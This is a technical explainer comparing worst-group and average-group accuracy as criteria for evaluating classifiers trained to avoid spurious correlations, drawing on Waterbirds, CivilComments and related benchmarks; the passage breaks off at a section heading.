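# Worst-group accuracy and average-group accuracy as criteria for debiased training

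## The groups and the accuracies being compared

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. It can score well overall by relying on a spurious attribute, a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network fails on patients for whom token and disease do not go together. Debiased training is a family of machine-learning methods that change the data, the training objective or the trained model to reduce this reliance.

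To test whether debiased training has worked, researchers divide the test data into groups and measure the accuracy on each. They then report the unweighted mean of those accuracies, called the average-group accuracy (AGA), or the lowest of them, called the worst-group accuracy (WGA). WGA is more often the main measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) both use it this way and report an "average accuracy" beside it. That average is often not AGA.

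### The Waterbirds task

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset that most of this literature uses as its example. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The background is the spurious attribute because it predicts the label very well but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird.

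A group is one class combined with one value of the attribute, written $g = (y, a)$ in *NeuronTune* (2025). Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | the right label |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | the wrong label |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | the wrong label |
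| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | the right label |

The two groups with mismatched backgrounds are the minority groups. Waterbirds on land are rare because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images and only 5% of those have a land background.

### Why ordinary training tolerates the failure

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the classifier $h$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The same average can be sorted by group:

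$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)\;=\;\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,R_g(h)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $R_g(h)$ is the average loss on that group. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) write the objective in this second form in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so a given reduction in the average loss on landbirds on land lowers the objective 62 times as much as the same reduction on waterbirds on land. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives the same explanation for why ERM does well on average and badly on minority groups.

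A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and every image in the two minority groups wrong. Once a network has learned this rule, only the remaining 240 images do much to push it towards using features of the bird itself. Whether a network learns to use the background first depends on how hard the two cues are to learn. Ye and colleagues argue that an ERM model will favour the spurious attribute when it is the easier feature, and connect this with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones even when both predict the label equally well.

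This account needs correcting for large networks, which can fit the 240 exceptions too. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it classified every training image correctly in all four groups. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The network had fitted the rare images without learning enough from them to classify new ones well. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, describe this as memorising the few exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large network weights, so that the network could no longer fit everything, ERM did poorly on the small groups even in training. The average training accuracy was 97.6%, but the lowest group training accuracy was 35.7%. ERM takes into account only the average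 loss, which is low in both cases.

### Three accuracies and a fourth

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the classifier gets right, $m_g$ the number of test examples in that group, $m$ the size of the whole test set and $|G|$ the number of groups. Then:

$$\text{Sample-average accuracy}=\sum_{g}\frac{m_g}{m}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

$$\text{AGA}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\mathrm{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{WGA}=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

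Sample-average accuracy is simply the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, so large groups count for more. AGA gives each group the same weight whatever its size. WGA ignores every group except the lowest. (Ye and colleagues print formulas for AGA and WGA with an inequality sign where an equality sign belongs. Anyone who copies them into code will get error rates.)

Suppose a classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of ERM. On new data with the same mix of groups as the training set, the sample-average accuracy would be

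$$\frac{3498\times 99+184\times 80+56\times 60+1057\times 95}{4795}=96.9\%$$

while the AGA is $(99+80+60+95)/4 = 83.5\%$ and the WGA is 60%.

If the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land falls from 60% to zero, the weighted average drops only from 96.9% to 96.2%. AGA drops by 15 points to 68.5%, and WGA drops to zero. With four groups, a change in one group's accuracy moves AGA by a quarter of that change. It moves the weighted average by the change multiplied by the group's share of the data, which is 1.2% here.

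Worst-class accuracy is a fourth measure, the lowest of the accuracies on each class. It can be computed on any labelled test set, because it needs only the class labels and no record of the background. How much a weak group lowers it depends on the mix of backgrounds within the class. In the invented example, waterbirds are the worst class. Their accuracy is 93.2% if 95% of them have water behind them, as in training, and 77.5% if half do.

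### The same name for different numbers

Published papers do not name these accuracies consistently, and the Waterbirds test set adds to the confusion. Sagawa and colleagues split each class of test birds equally between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups would have enough images for a usable estimate, but they did not make the two classes equal in size. The share of test images classified correctly is therefore neither AGA nor the accuracy to expect on data that resembles the training set. For the invented classifier, this share would be about 86.7% if the test set had landbirds and waterbirds in the training proportions.

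Sagawa and colleagues measured the accuracy on each test group and weighted the results by the groups' shares of the training set to get an average for the training mix. Their 97.3% for ERM is such an average. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) follows them and calls it "adjusted average accuracy". But *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "adjusted accuracy" for the accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is AGA. For the invented classifier, the weighted average would be 96.9% and AGA would be 83.5%.

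The term "balanced" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues use "balanced accuracy" for the mean of the accuracies on each *class*, whereas Mahajan and colleagues use "group-balanced accuracy" for average-group accuracy (AGA). Mahajan and colleagues compute average, group-balanced and worst-group accuracy as three separate measures, which leaves little doubt about what they mean by each term. Other papers call AGA "unbiased accuracy".

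"Average accuracy" with no qualifier usually means the accuracy over all test examples, which equals AGA if every group has the same number of test examples. This seems to be true of BFFHQ, a dataset of faces with age as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Pastore and colleagues describe its 1,000 test images as uniformly distributed over the two attributes, so the 79.8% average accuracy they report for ERM should be an AGA. They also describe the Waterbirds test set as balanced. Half of its images do have a matching background, but its classes are unequal in size, so its plain average is not an AGA.

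These differences can look like differences between models. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists ERM on Waterbirds at 64.9% for the worst group and 90.7% on average, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% and 97.3%. The newer model's average is almost seven points lower even though its worst-group accuracy is higher. Different weights in the average are a more likely explanation than a worse network, but the caption for the newer figures, "worst and average group accuracy", does not make clear which average was used.

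"Bias-conflicting accuracy" covers only the groups where the cue misleads, which in Waterbirds are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Ye and colleagues define it as the mean of those groups' accuracies, which is 70% for the invented classifier. Pastore and colleagues compute it over all the conflicting examples together, so the larger of the two groups counts for more. Neither version can be lower than WGA, because both are averages of group accuracies and WGA is the lowest group accuracy.

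Conflicting accuracy and worst-group accuracy are easy to mix up, as a table in Pastore and colleagues shows. For Waterbirds, it lists Group DRO (described below) with an average accuracy of 93.5% and a conflicting accuracy of 91.4%, but Sagawa and colleagues had published those figures as the training-weighted average and the *worst-group* accuracy. Conflicting accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, so Group DRO's must be at least 91.4% and is probably higher. Pastore and colleagues report 89.4% for their own method and describe it as almost matching Group DRO, but on a like-for-like comparison the gap would be two points or more.

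To compare two papers, readers must first find out how each computed its average. They don't need to do this for a paper that reports the accuracy on every group, because they can calculate AGA, WGA and a weighted average for any mix of groups from those figures.

### The training methods

ERM is the usual baseline, and the simplest alternatives change how much each group counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that all groups have the same total influence. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Subsampling, as *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) describes it, discards examples until all groups are the same size, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. Even so, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*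 (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that both kinds of balancing matched the worst-group accuracy of the leading methods of the time and trained faster.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss by the highest of the group losses and minimises that:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{g}\;R_g(h)$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight that rises while the group's loss is high, and uses it to scale the network updates from that group's examples. The method also needs regularization, such as a strong penalty on the network's weights, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the new objective with nothing to correct.

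Deep feature reweighting (DFR), proposed by Kirichenko (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trains a network by ERM and then retrains only its last layer on a small set of data in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The premise is that the ERM network has already learned features of both the bird and the background, and that only their weights are wrong. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the retraining step as logistic regression, a linear classifier, on group-balanced data.

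Just Train Twice (JTT) is designed for cases where the training data has no attribute labels. It trains a first model by ERM, uses the training examples that model misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority groups, and then trains a second model with more weight on those examples.

The methods also require different amounts of labelling, which matters when a table ranks them together. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* places Group DRO among the methods that need group labels for the training data, and JTT and DFR among those that need them only for the validation data, the held-out examples on which researchers tune a method. DFR uses those labels more heavily than JTT, because the version that Yang and colleagues tested retrains the last layer on the labelled validation examples.

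### The common datasets

Four datasets recur in published comparisons. The counts below come from Yang and colleagues, who also measured how strongly the attribute and label are associated in each training set. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Association of attribute and label |
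|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4 | 4,795 | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%) | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 0.11 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of one of eight demographic identities | 16 | 148,304 | 31,282 (21.1%) | 1,003 (0.7%) | 0.02 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction between two sentences | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) | 0.04 |

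The smallest group is about 1% of the training set in all four datasets. In CelebA it is blond men, and in MultiNLI it is sentence pairs where the first entails the second and the second contains a word such as "never" or "nobody". The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 examples, while those in the other datasets have a thousand or more, so any estimate based on it is noisier.

The last column gives reason for caution about treating the four datasets as versions of one problem. In Waterbirds the background almost determines the label. In CivilComments and MultiNLI the association between attribute and label is close to zero over the whole training set, and Yang and colleagues class both as cases of imbalance between groups rather than of spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues had included MultiNLI because negation words are associated with contradiction. These two views can be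 reconciled, because negation words occur in only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs, so a cue that is strong where it appears still adds little to a measure taken over all the pairs. A low WGA on MultiNLI may reflect that cue or a group that is small or hard, and the accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

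## Deciding which failure the criterion has to show

When a classifier is deployed, the group proportions will seldom match those in its training or test set. Summarizing its group accuracies in one number requires deciding which proportions to prepare for and whether high accuracy on one group can make up for low accuracy on another. Choosing between average-group and worst-group accuracy settles both questions, often without discussion.

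### Accuracy on any mixture of the groups

Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ in some new set of data. The classifier gets a proportion $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ of that group right, so the group adds $q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$ to the overall proportion of correct answers. Adding up the groups gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}(q)=\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1$$

With the training shares as weights, this is the average that Sagawa and colleagues report. With equal weights it is AGA. WGA comes from the least favourable weights. No group's accuracy is below WGA, so

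$$\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g\;\ge\;\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{WGA}\;=\;\mathrm{WGA}$$

and the two sides are equal when the worst group makes up all of the data. Sagawa and colleagues use the same reasoning, applied to losses, to arrive at Group DRO. They look for the classifier with the lowest loss on its worst mixture. Since the loss on a mixture is linear in the shares, no mixture can be worse than the worst single group. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, draw the consequence for evaluation: WGA is a lower bound on overall accuracy however the proportions of the groups change.

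The invented classifier from the previous section had group accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%, so its AGA is 83.5%. On a site where half the birds are landbirds on land and half are waterbirds on land, it would get 79.5% right. No mixture of the four groups can bring its overall accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of its worst group.

AGA is also the expected accuracy when the mixture is unknown and every possible set of group shares is equally likely, because each group's expected share is then $1/|G|$. WGA is the minimum accuracy over all mixtures.

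Many evaluators have partial knowledge of the group proportions. If they know that no group will make up more than half of the data, the worst mixture is equal parts of the two weakest groups, and the invented classifier is 70% accurate on it. If no group can exceed a third, the worst case is the mean of the three weakest groups, 78.3%. If no group can exceed a quarter, only the equal mixture is possible, and the worst case is AGA. In general, if no group can exceed $1/k$ of the data, the worst case is the mean of the $k$ lowest group accuracies. WGA is the right guarantee when an evaluator can't rule out any mixture, but is too pessimistic otherwise.

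### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same between training and test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from their training data, includes this assumption in its definition of subpopulation shift. Under that definition, every test group also occurs in training, and only the proportions of the groups change. In Waterbirds, for example, a new site may have far more waterbirds on land, but they have to be the same kinds of bird on the same kinds of land as in training.

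In one of the WILDS datasets, accuracy fell within a group over time. The task is to classify how a building or piece of land is used from a satellite image, and the groups are five regions of the world. Koh and colleagues trained a network by ERM on images from before 2013. On held-out images from the same years, its accuracy was 59.7% on average and 58.3% in the worst region. On images from 2016 onwards, the average was 53.0%, but accuracy in the worst region, Africa, was 32.3%. Someone who had measured WGA on the older images would have expected at least 58.3% on any mixture of regions. A change in the mixture can't explain the drop, so what the images of Africa showed, or how it related to the labels, must have changed.

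Debiased models can fail in the same way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of one earlier method dropped by about 34.7% when the examples inside the minority group changed. AGA has the same limitation, because it too predicts performance only for the groups as they were when measured. Neither metric shows how a model performs on a group that nobody listed.

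### Four profiles of group accuracy

Four hypothetical classifiers for Waterbirds show how the criteria differ. The training-mix column weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set.

| Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Training mix | AGA | WGA | AGA minus WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 2 | 98 | 93.2 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
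| 98 | 98 | 98 | 2 | 96.9 if the failure is on waterbirds on land | 74 | 2 | 72 |
| 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74.0 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 26 | 89.3 if the failure is on waterbirds on land | 74 | 26 | 48 |

The last two columns are the same whichever group is weak, but the average over the training mix depends on which group it is. If the listed accuracies were exact, the (98, 98, 98, 2) classifier would get only 76.8% of the training mix right, because waterbirds on water make up 22% of it.

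Three of these classifiers have an AGA of 74%. One has a mediocre 74% accuracy on every group, one is good on three groups and poor on the fourth, and one gets almost everything in one group wrong. Their AGA is the same because a point gained on any group offsets a point lost on another. For example, (90, 90, 90, 26) is 16 points higher than the first classifier on each of three groups and 48 points lower on the fourth.

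WGA separates those three but is 2% for both (98, 2, 2, 98) and (98, 98, 98, 2), even though two groups are 96 points higher in the second and one is 96 points lower. WGA would also stay at 2% if a method raised only one of the two failing groups in (98, 2, 2, 98) to 98%. No gain outside the worst group affects WGA.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built a symmetric and an asymmetric training set for each dataset. In the symmetric set, the groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, so a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute is likely to fail on two groups. In the asymmetric set, the shares are 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%, so it is likely to fail on only one. A complete failure on the rare groups lowers AGA about twice as much in the symmetric case, although the classifier may rely on the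 spurious attribute just as heavily in both. WGA would be close to zero in both cases.

How much a good AGA rules out depends on the number of groups. Since no accuracy exceeds 100%,

$$\mathrm{WGA}\;\ge\;|G|\cdot\mathrm{AGA}-100\,(|G|-1)$$

with both accuracies in per cent. An AGA of 95% over four groups means that the worst group is at 80% or better. Over the 16 groups of CivilComments, the same AGA is compatible with a group at 20%.

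*VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing debiasing methods on images, recommends reporting WGA and the unweighted group mean (AGA) together. The pair distinguishes all four classifiers in the table, but it doesn't show which group is weak. *VB-Mitigator* also warns that accuracy on a balanced test set can miss differences in how a model reacts to different biases. If the test set is balanced over groups, that accuracy is AGA, so the warning applies to AGA as well.

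### Whether equal weights are neutral

The usual argument for AGA is that it privileges no group. Delzer and Bender chose it for this reason, as a measure of balanced performance that assumes nothing about each group's importance. Improvement in any group counts, which helps a researcher who wants to know whether a method has helped at all.

But weighting the groups equally makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training mix, just as reweighting does in training. The evaluator may want this, but it is a judgement about importance, and it depends on how someone drew the groups.

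For the classifier with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 26%, AGA can differ by almost 13 points for the same predictions, depending on how the data is divided into groups. Splitting the weak group in two, for instance by type of forest, gives an AGA of 64.4% over the five groups if accuracy is 26% in both halves. Splitting one of the strong groups instead gives an AGA of 77.2% if accuracy is 90% in both halves.

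Koh and colleagues made a decision of this kind when they defined the CivilComments groups in WILDS. They merged five of the original identity labels into one LGBTQ identity and five others into "other religions" to estimate the accuracies better. These are two of the eight identities, so AGA gives them a quarter of the weight. If the ten labels had stayed separate, they would have been ten of sixteen, with five eighths of the weight.

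WGA also depends on the division, but splitting a strong group so that it counts twice cannot raise it. The accuracy of a whole group lies between those of its parts, so WGA stays the same if the parts have equal accuracy and can only fall if they differ. A finer division can therefore reveal a weakness that WGA over the coarser groups missed.

Training can also weight the groups equally. Stromberg and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting are equivalent because both give every group a share of $1/|G|$. The training objective is then the equally weighted average of the group losses, which is the loss counterpart of AGA. A researcher who balances the groups and reports WGA is therefore training for one criterion and evaluating by the other. This can work well, as Idrissi and colleagues found, but the objective does not enforce a high WGA.

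### The case for the worst group

The best-known justification for WGA is that it guarantees a minimum accuracy when the mixture of groups is unknown. The obvious objection is that a mixture of only waterbirds on land will never occur. Sagawa and colleagues similarly object that broader forms of robust optimisation can produce overly pessimistic models by optimising for implausible data. To avoid this, they define the possible test sets through known groups, but their set still includes single-group mixtures, and these determine the result. An evaluator with good reason to cap each group's share should calculate the worst case under that cap.

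Fairness is another reason to use worst-group accuracy, and it applies whether or not an extreme mixture of groups is plausible. If the groups consist of people, each group's accuracy matters to its members, whatever their share of the population. Yang and colleagues note that when demographic attributes define the groups, maximising worst-group performance is the same as minimax fairness, which means choosing the model that minimises the largest group loss. Political philosophers call this principle maximin. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe it as tolerating inequalities so long as they benefit the disadvantaged.

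This argument has less force for many of the standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the groups are combinations of bird type and background, such as waterbirds in a forest, so they contain no people to whom anything is owed. In CivilComments, the groups are comments that *mention* an identity, and their writers may not share it, so low accuracy on a group may harm the people mentioned, the writers or the readers.

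A low WGA is also not always the model's fault. Koh and colleagues warn that some groups may have noisier labels or be harder to classify, for example because annotators disagree more about comments that mention a particular identity. If the labels limit every model to 70% accuracy on one group, WGA cannot exceed 70%, and it cannot distinguish between models that reach that limit, even if they differ widely on all the other groups.

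One could also give extra weight to the worse-off groups without ignoring the rest, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. A simple way is to average the square roots of the four accuracies and square the result. The level classifier then scores 74.0, (90, 90, 90, 26) scores 70.4, (98, 98, 98, 2) scores 60.5 and (98, 2, 2, 98) scores 32.0, so no two are tied. However, it is hard to defend the square root over any other curve. AGA and WGA are at least simple enough for readers to see how they weight the groups.

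### Levelling down

One way to measure inequality between groups is the gap in their accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* gives minimising the gap between worst-group and average accuracy as its objective. But a gap can close because the better-off groups get worse. This is the levelling-down objection, which philosophers first raised against the view that equality is good in itself, whatever happens to anyone's welfare.

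Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of an imagined system that predicts lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of those who will develop the disease. Its designers can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and the designers can close the remaining gap only by changing some predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient is better off.

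Such a result follows from how researchers usually select models. A requirement that two groups have equal recall does not specify what that recall should be. Researchers then choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and the way to meet it that loses the least accuracy is often to change uncertain predictions to positive in one group and to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with three different equality measures. Each time, the rate being equalized rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. They concede that these runs do not show whether the rise required the fall. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most of the fairness methods reduced average recall for *every* group.

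Levelling down lowers accuracy on at least one group and raises it on none. This always lowers AGA and never raises WGA, but it can shrink the gap, so only the gap can reward it. The table shows the effects of three different changes to the classifier with one weak group.

| Group accuracies | AGA | WGA | AGA minus WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 90, 90, 90, 26 | 74 | 26 | 48 |
| Strong groups fall to the level of the weak one: 26, 26, 26, 26 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
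| Strong groups fall and the weak one gains a point: 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Strong groups improve: 98, 98, 98, 26 | 80 | 26 | 54 |

Only the gap improves under pure levelling down. WGA stays the same as long as no group drops below the old minimum, and if ties in WGA are broken by AGA, the levelled-down model ranks lower. WGA does improve when every group moves to 27%, although three groups lose 63 points each and the weakest gains only one. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not call this levelling down if the gain required the losses, because they object to losses that help nobody. Few people would accept the trade even so, and a reader who sees only WGA will not notice it.

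The gap between AGA and WGA also penalises improvement. It widens from 48 to 54 points when the strong groups get better. It is also 48 points for both (98, 2, 2, 98) and (90, 90, 90, 26), although the second set is 24 points better on both AGA and WGA.

Debiased training can narrow the gap between average and worst-group accuracy mainly by raising worst-group accuracy, not by lowering the average. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, with a strong penalty on the network's weights, ERM reached 95.8% on average and 37.8% on the worst group, while Group DRO reached 93.5% and 86.7%. The gap shrank by 51.2 points, and both accuracies are needed to see that 48.9 of those points came from the rise in worst-group accuracy and 2.3 from the fall in the average.

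Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps between groups as a warning that a system may be treating groups differently, but they object to choosing models by those gaps. They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group has to reach. With accuracy as the rate, a floor of 70% means that WGA must be at least 70%. Above the floor, an evaluator can prefer the model with the higher AGA. The hard part is justifying the floor, which depends on the consequences of errors in the application.

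### Why WILDS judges CivilComments by its worst group

The competition that first used the CivilComments data scored entries by a weighted combination of several measures. One was the area under the curve (AUC) for each identity, which is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning that identity gets a higher toxicity score than a non-toxic one mentioning it. After discussion with the dataset's creators, Koh and colleagues replaced the combination with worst-group accuracy, because it is simpler and because AUC within a subgroup can be misleading.

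AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier ranks all comments that mention Black people correctly among themselves but scores every one of them too high, the AUC for that identity is still perfect. A moderation system with a single threshold for all comments will flag many harmless comments that mention Black people, and only a separate threshold for each identity would prevent this. These errors do lower accuracy measured at the single threshold.

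Grouping comments only by the eight identities would have given eight groups, but a classifier can be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. Splitting each identity by label (toxic or harmless) gives 16 groups and separates the two errors.

The accuracies differ widely in these results. ERM reached 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often changed these to 89.8% and 69.2%. For Group DRO applied to the two classes, Koh and colleagues list the accuracy on each of the 16 groups, and the mean of these figures, the AGA, is 78.4%. The same model has an average accuracy of 90.2% and a WGA of 69.1%. The AGA is so far below the average accuracy because half of the groups consist of toxic comments, which are rarer and harder for the model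 to classify.

WGA gives a weaker guarantee on CivilComments than on Waterbirds. The 16 groups overlap, and at least 46% of the test comments mention none of the identities and so belong to no group. WGA bounds accuracy on mixtures of the 16 groups, but not on the remaining comments. Papers also differ on whether they include those comments. The test set that Yang and colleagues use has 71,854 examples, which is the sum of the 16 group sizes in WILDS, so it appears to leave out comments without an identity and to count other comments once for each identity they mention. Their average accuracy on CivilComments is therefore not comparable with the average accuracy reported in WILDS.

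Koh and colleagues also note that WGA treats a wrongly flagged comment and an overlooked toxic one as equally bad, which a moderation service might not. They add that models may do worse on comments that mention several identities at once, but these are too rare in the data to give a good estimate of accuracy.

WILDS uses WGA for only some of its datasets. When the test data come from hospitals or cameras the model has never seen, the aim is usually a low average error. For product reviews by thousands of users, WILDS uses the accuracy at the 10th percentile of users, so a high score requires good accuracy for most users but doesn't depend on one unusual reviewer.

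### Overall accuracy and the worst group as models grow

People who choose a ready-made model often have only its overall accuracy to go by. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how well overall accuracy works as a guide to choosing vision-language models. These models learn from pairs of images and captions, and can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. The researchers tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further.

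Overall accuracy was measured on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday images. WGA was measured on two other datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell urban cars from country cars while both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may point to the wrong answer. Combining the two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object gives eight groups.

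| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model, all else equal | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

Larger models were nearly always better on ImageNet, but model size was almost unrelated to UrbanCars WGA. ImageNet accuracy was also only weakly related to UrbanCars WGA, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had UrbanCars WGAs of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

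The mean loss of 4.22 points is weaker evidence that increasing model size harms WGA. The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 sets of matched models, so many of them share a model. The changes in UrbanCars WGA range from a fall of 48 points to a rise of 35, with 12 rises, 13 falls and one tie. They support little beyond the conclusion that model size is an unreliable guide to WGA on this dataset.

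The comparison between ImageNet accuracy and UrbanCars WGA also does not isolate the effect of taking a minimum, because the images and the task differ as well as the way of summarizing the results. Isolating that effect would require AGA and WGA on the same test set. The accuracies within UrbanCars come closer to such a comparison. Sarridis and colleagues found a rank correlation between model size and accuracy of 0.52 on images where background and object both agree with the class, and of 0.16 where both conflict with it. Larger models therefore tended to do better mainly where the surroundings helped, and an average over all the groups would have mixed that gain with the much weaker trend on images where the surroundings misled.

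## When the two criteria prefer different models

AGA and WGA summarize the same group accuracies, so each loosely constrains the other, but one model can still have the higher AGA while another has the higher WGA. Making a model rely less on the spurious attribute usually raises both. Shifting its decision boundary between two classes can raise one and lower the other. Debiased training often makes both changes.

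### The range that AGA leaves for WGA

The previous section gave the lowest WGA that a given AGA allows. There is also an upper limit, because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their mean. With $K$ for the number of groups and accuracies as fractions between 0 and 1, the full range is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;K\cdot\mathrm{AGA}-(K-1)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathrm{WGA}\;\le\;\mathrm{AGA}$$

With four groups, an average-group accuracy of 90% allows a worst-group accuracy anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if the other three groups are at 100%, and 90% if all four groups have the same accuracy.

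With $K$ groups, the worst-group error is between one and $K$ times the mean group error. The two criteria can therefore rank two models differently only if the models' mean errors differ by less than a factor of $K$. For example, with four groups, a model with an AGA of 98% has a WGA of at least 92%. A model with an AGA of 91% has a WGA of at most 91%, so it is worse on both criteria. Published differences in AGA are rarely that large, so the bounds usually don't determine which model has the higher WGA.

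The upper limit also provides a quick check on published tables. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists one subsampled model with an AGA of 77.7% and a WGA of 83.7%. The minimum of a set of numbers cannot exceed their mean, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The figures would satisfy the bounds if they were swapped.

The difference between AGA and WGA is the average amount by which the groups exceed the worst one. For models A and B,

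$$\mathrm{AGA}_A-\mathrm{AGA}_B=(\mathrm{WGA}_A-\mathrm{WGA}_B)+(\mathrm{gap}_A-\mathrm{gap}_B),\qquad \mathrm{gap}=\mathrm{AGA}-\mathrm{WGA}$$

If model A has a lower WGA than model B, it has a higher AGA if and only if its gap (AGA minus WGA) is wider than B's by more than the difference in WGA. For example, if B's group accuracies are 85%, 85%, 85% and 75%, and A's are 95%, 95%, 95% and 70%, then A's WGA is 5 points lower but its gap is 11.25 points wider, so its AGA is 6.25 points higher. The criteria disagree about a change to a model when the minimum and the sum of its group accuracies move in opposite directions.

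### Why relying less on the spurious attribute raises both

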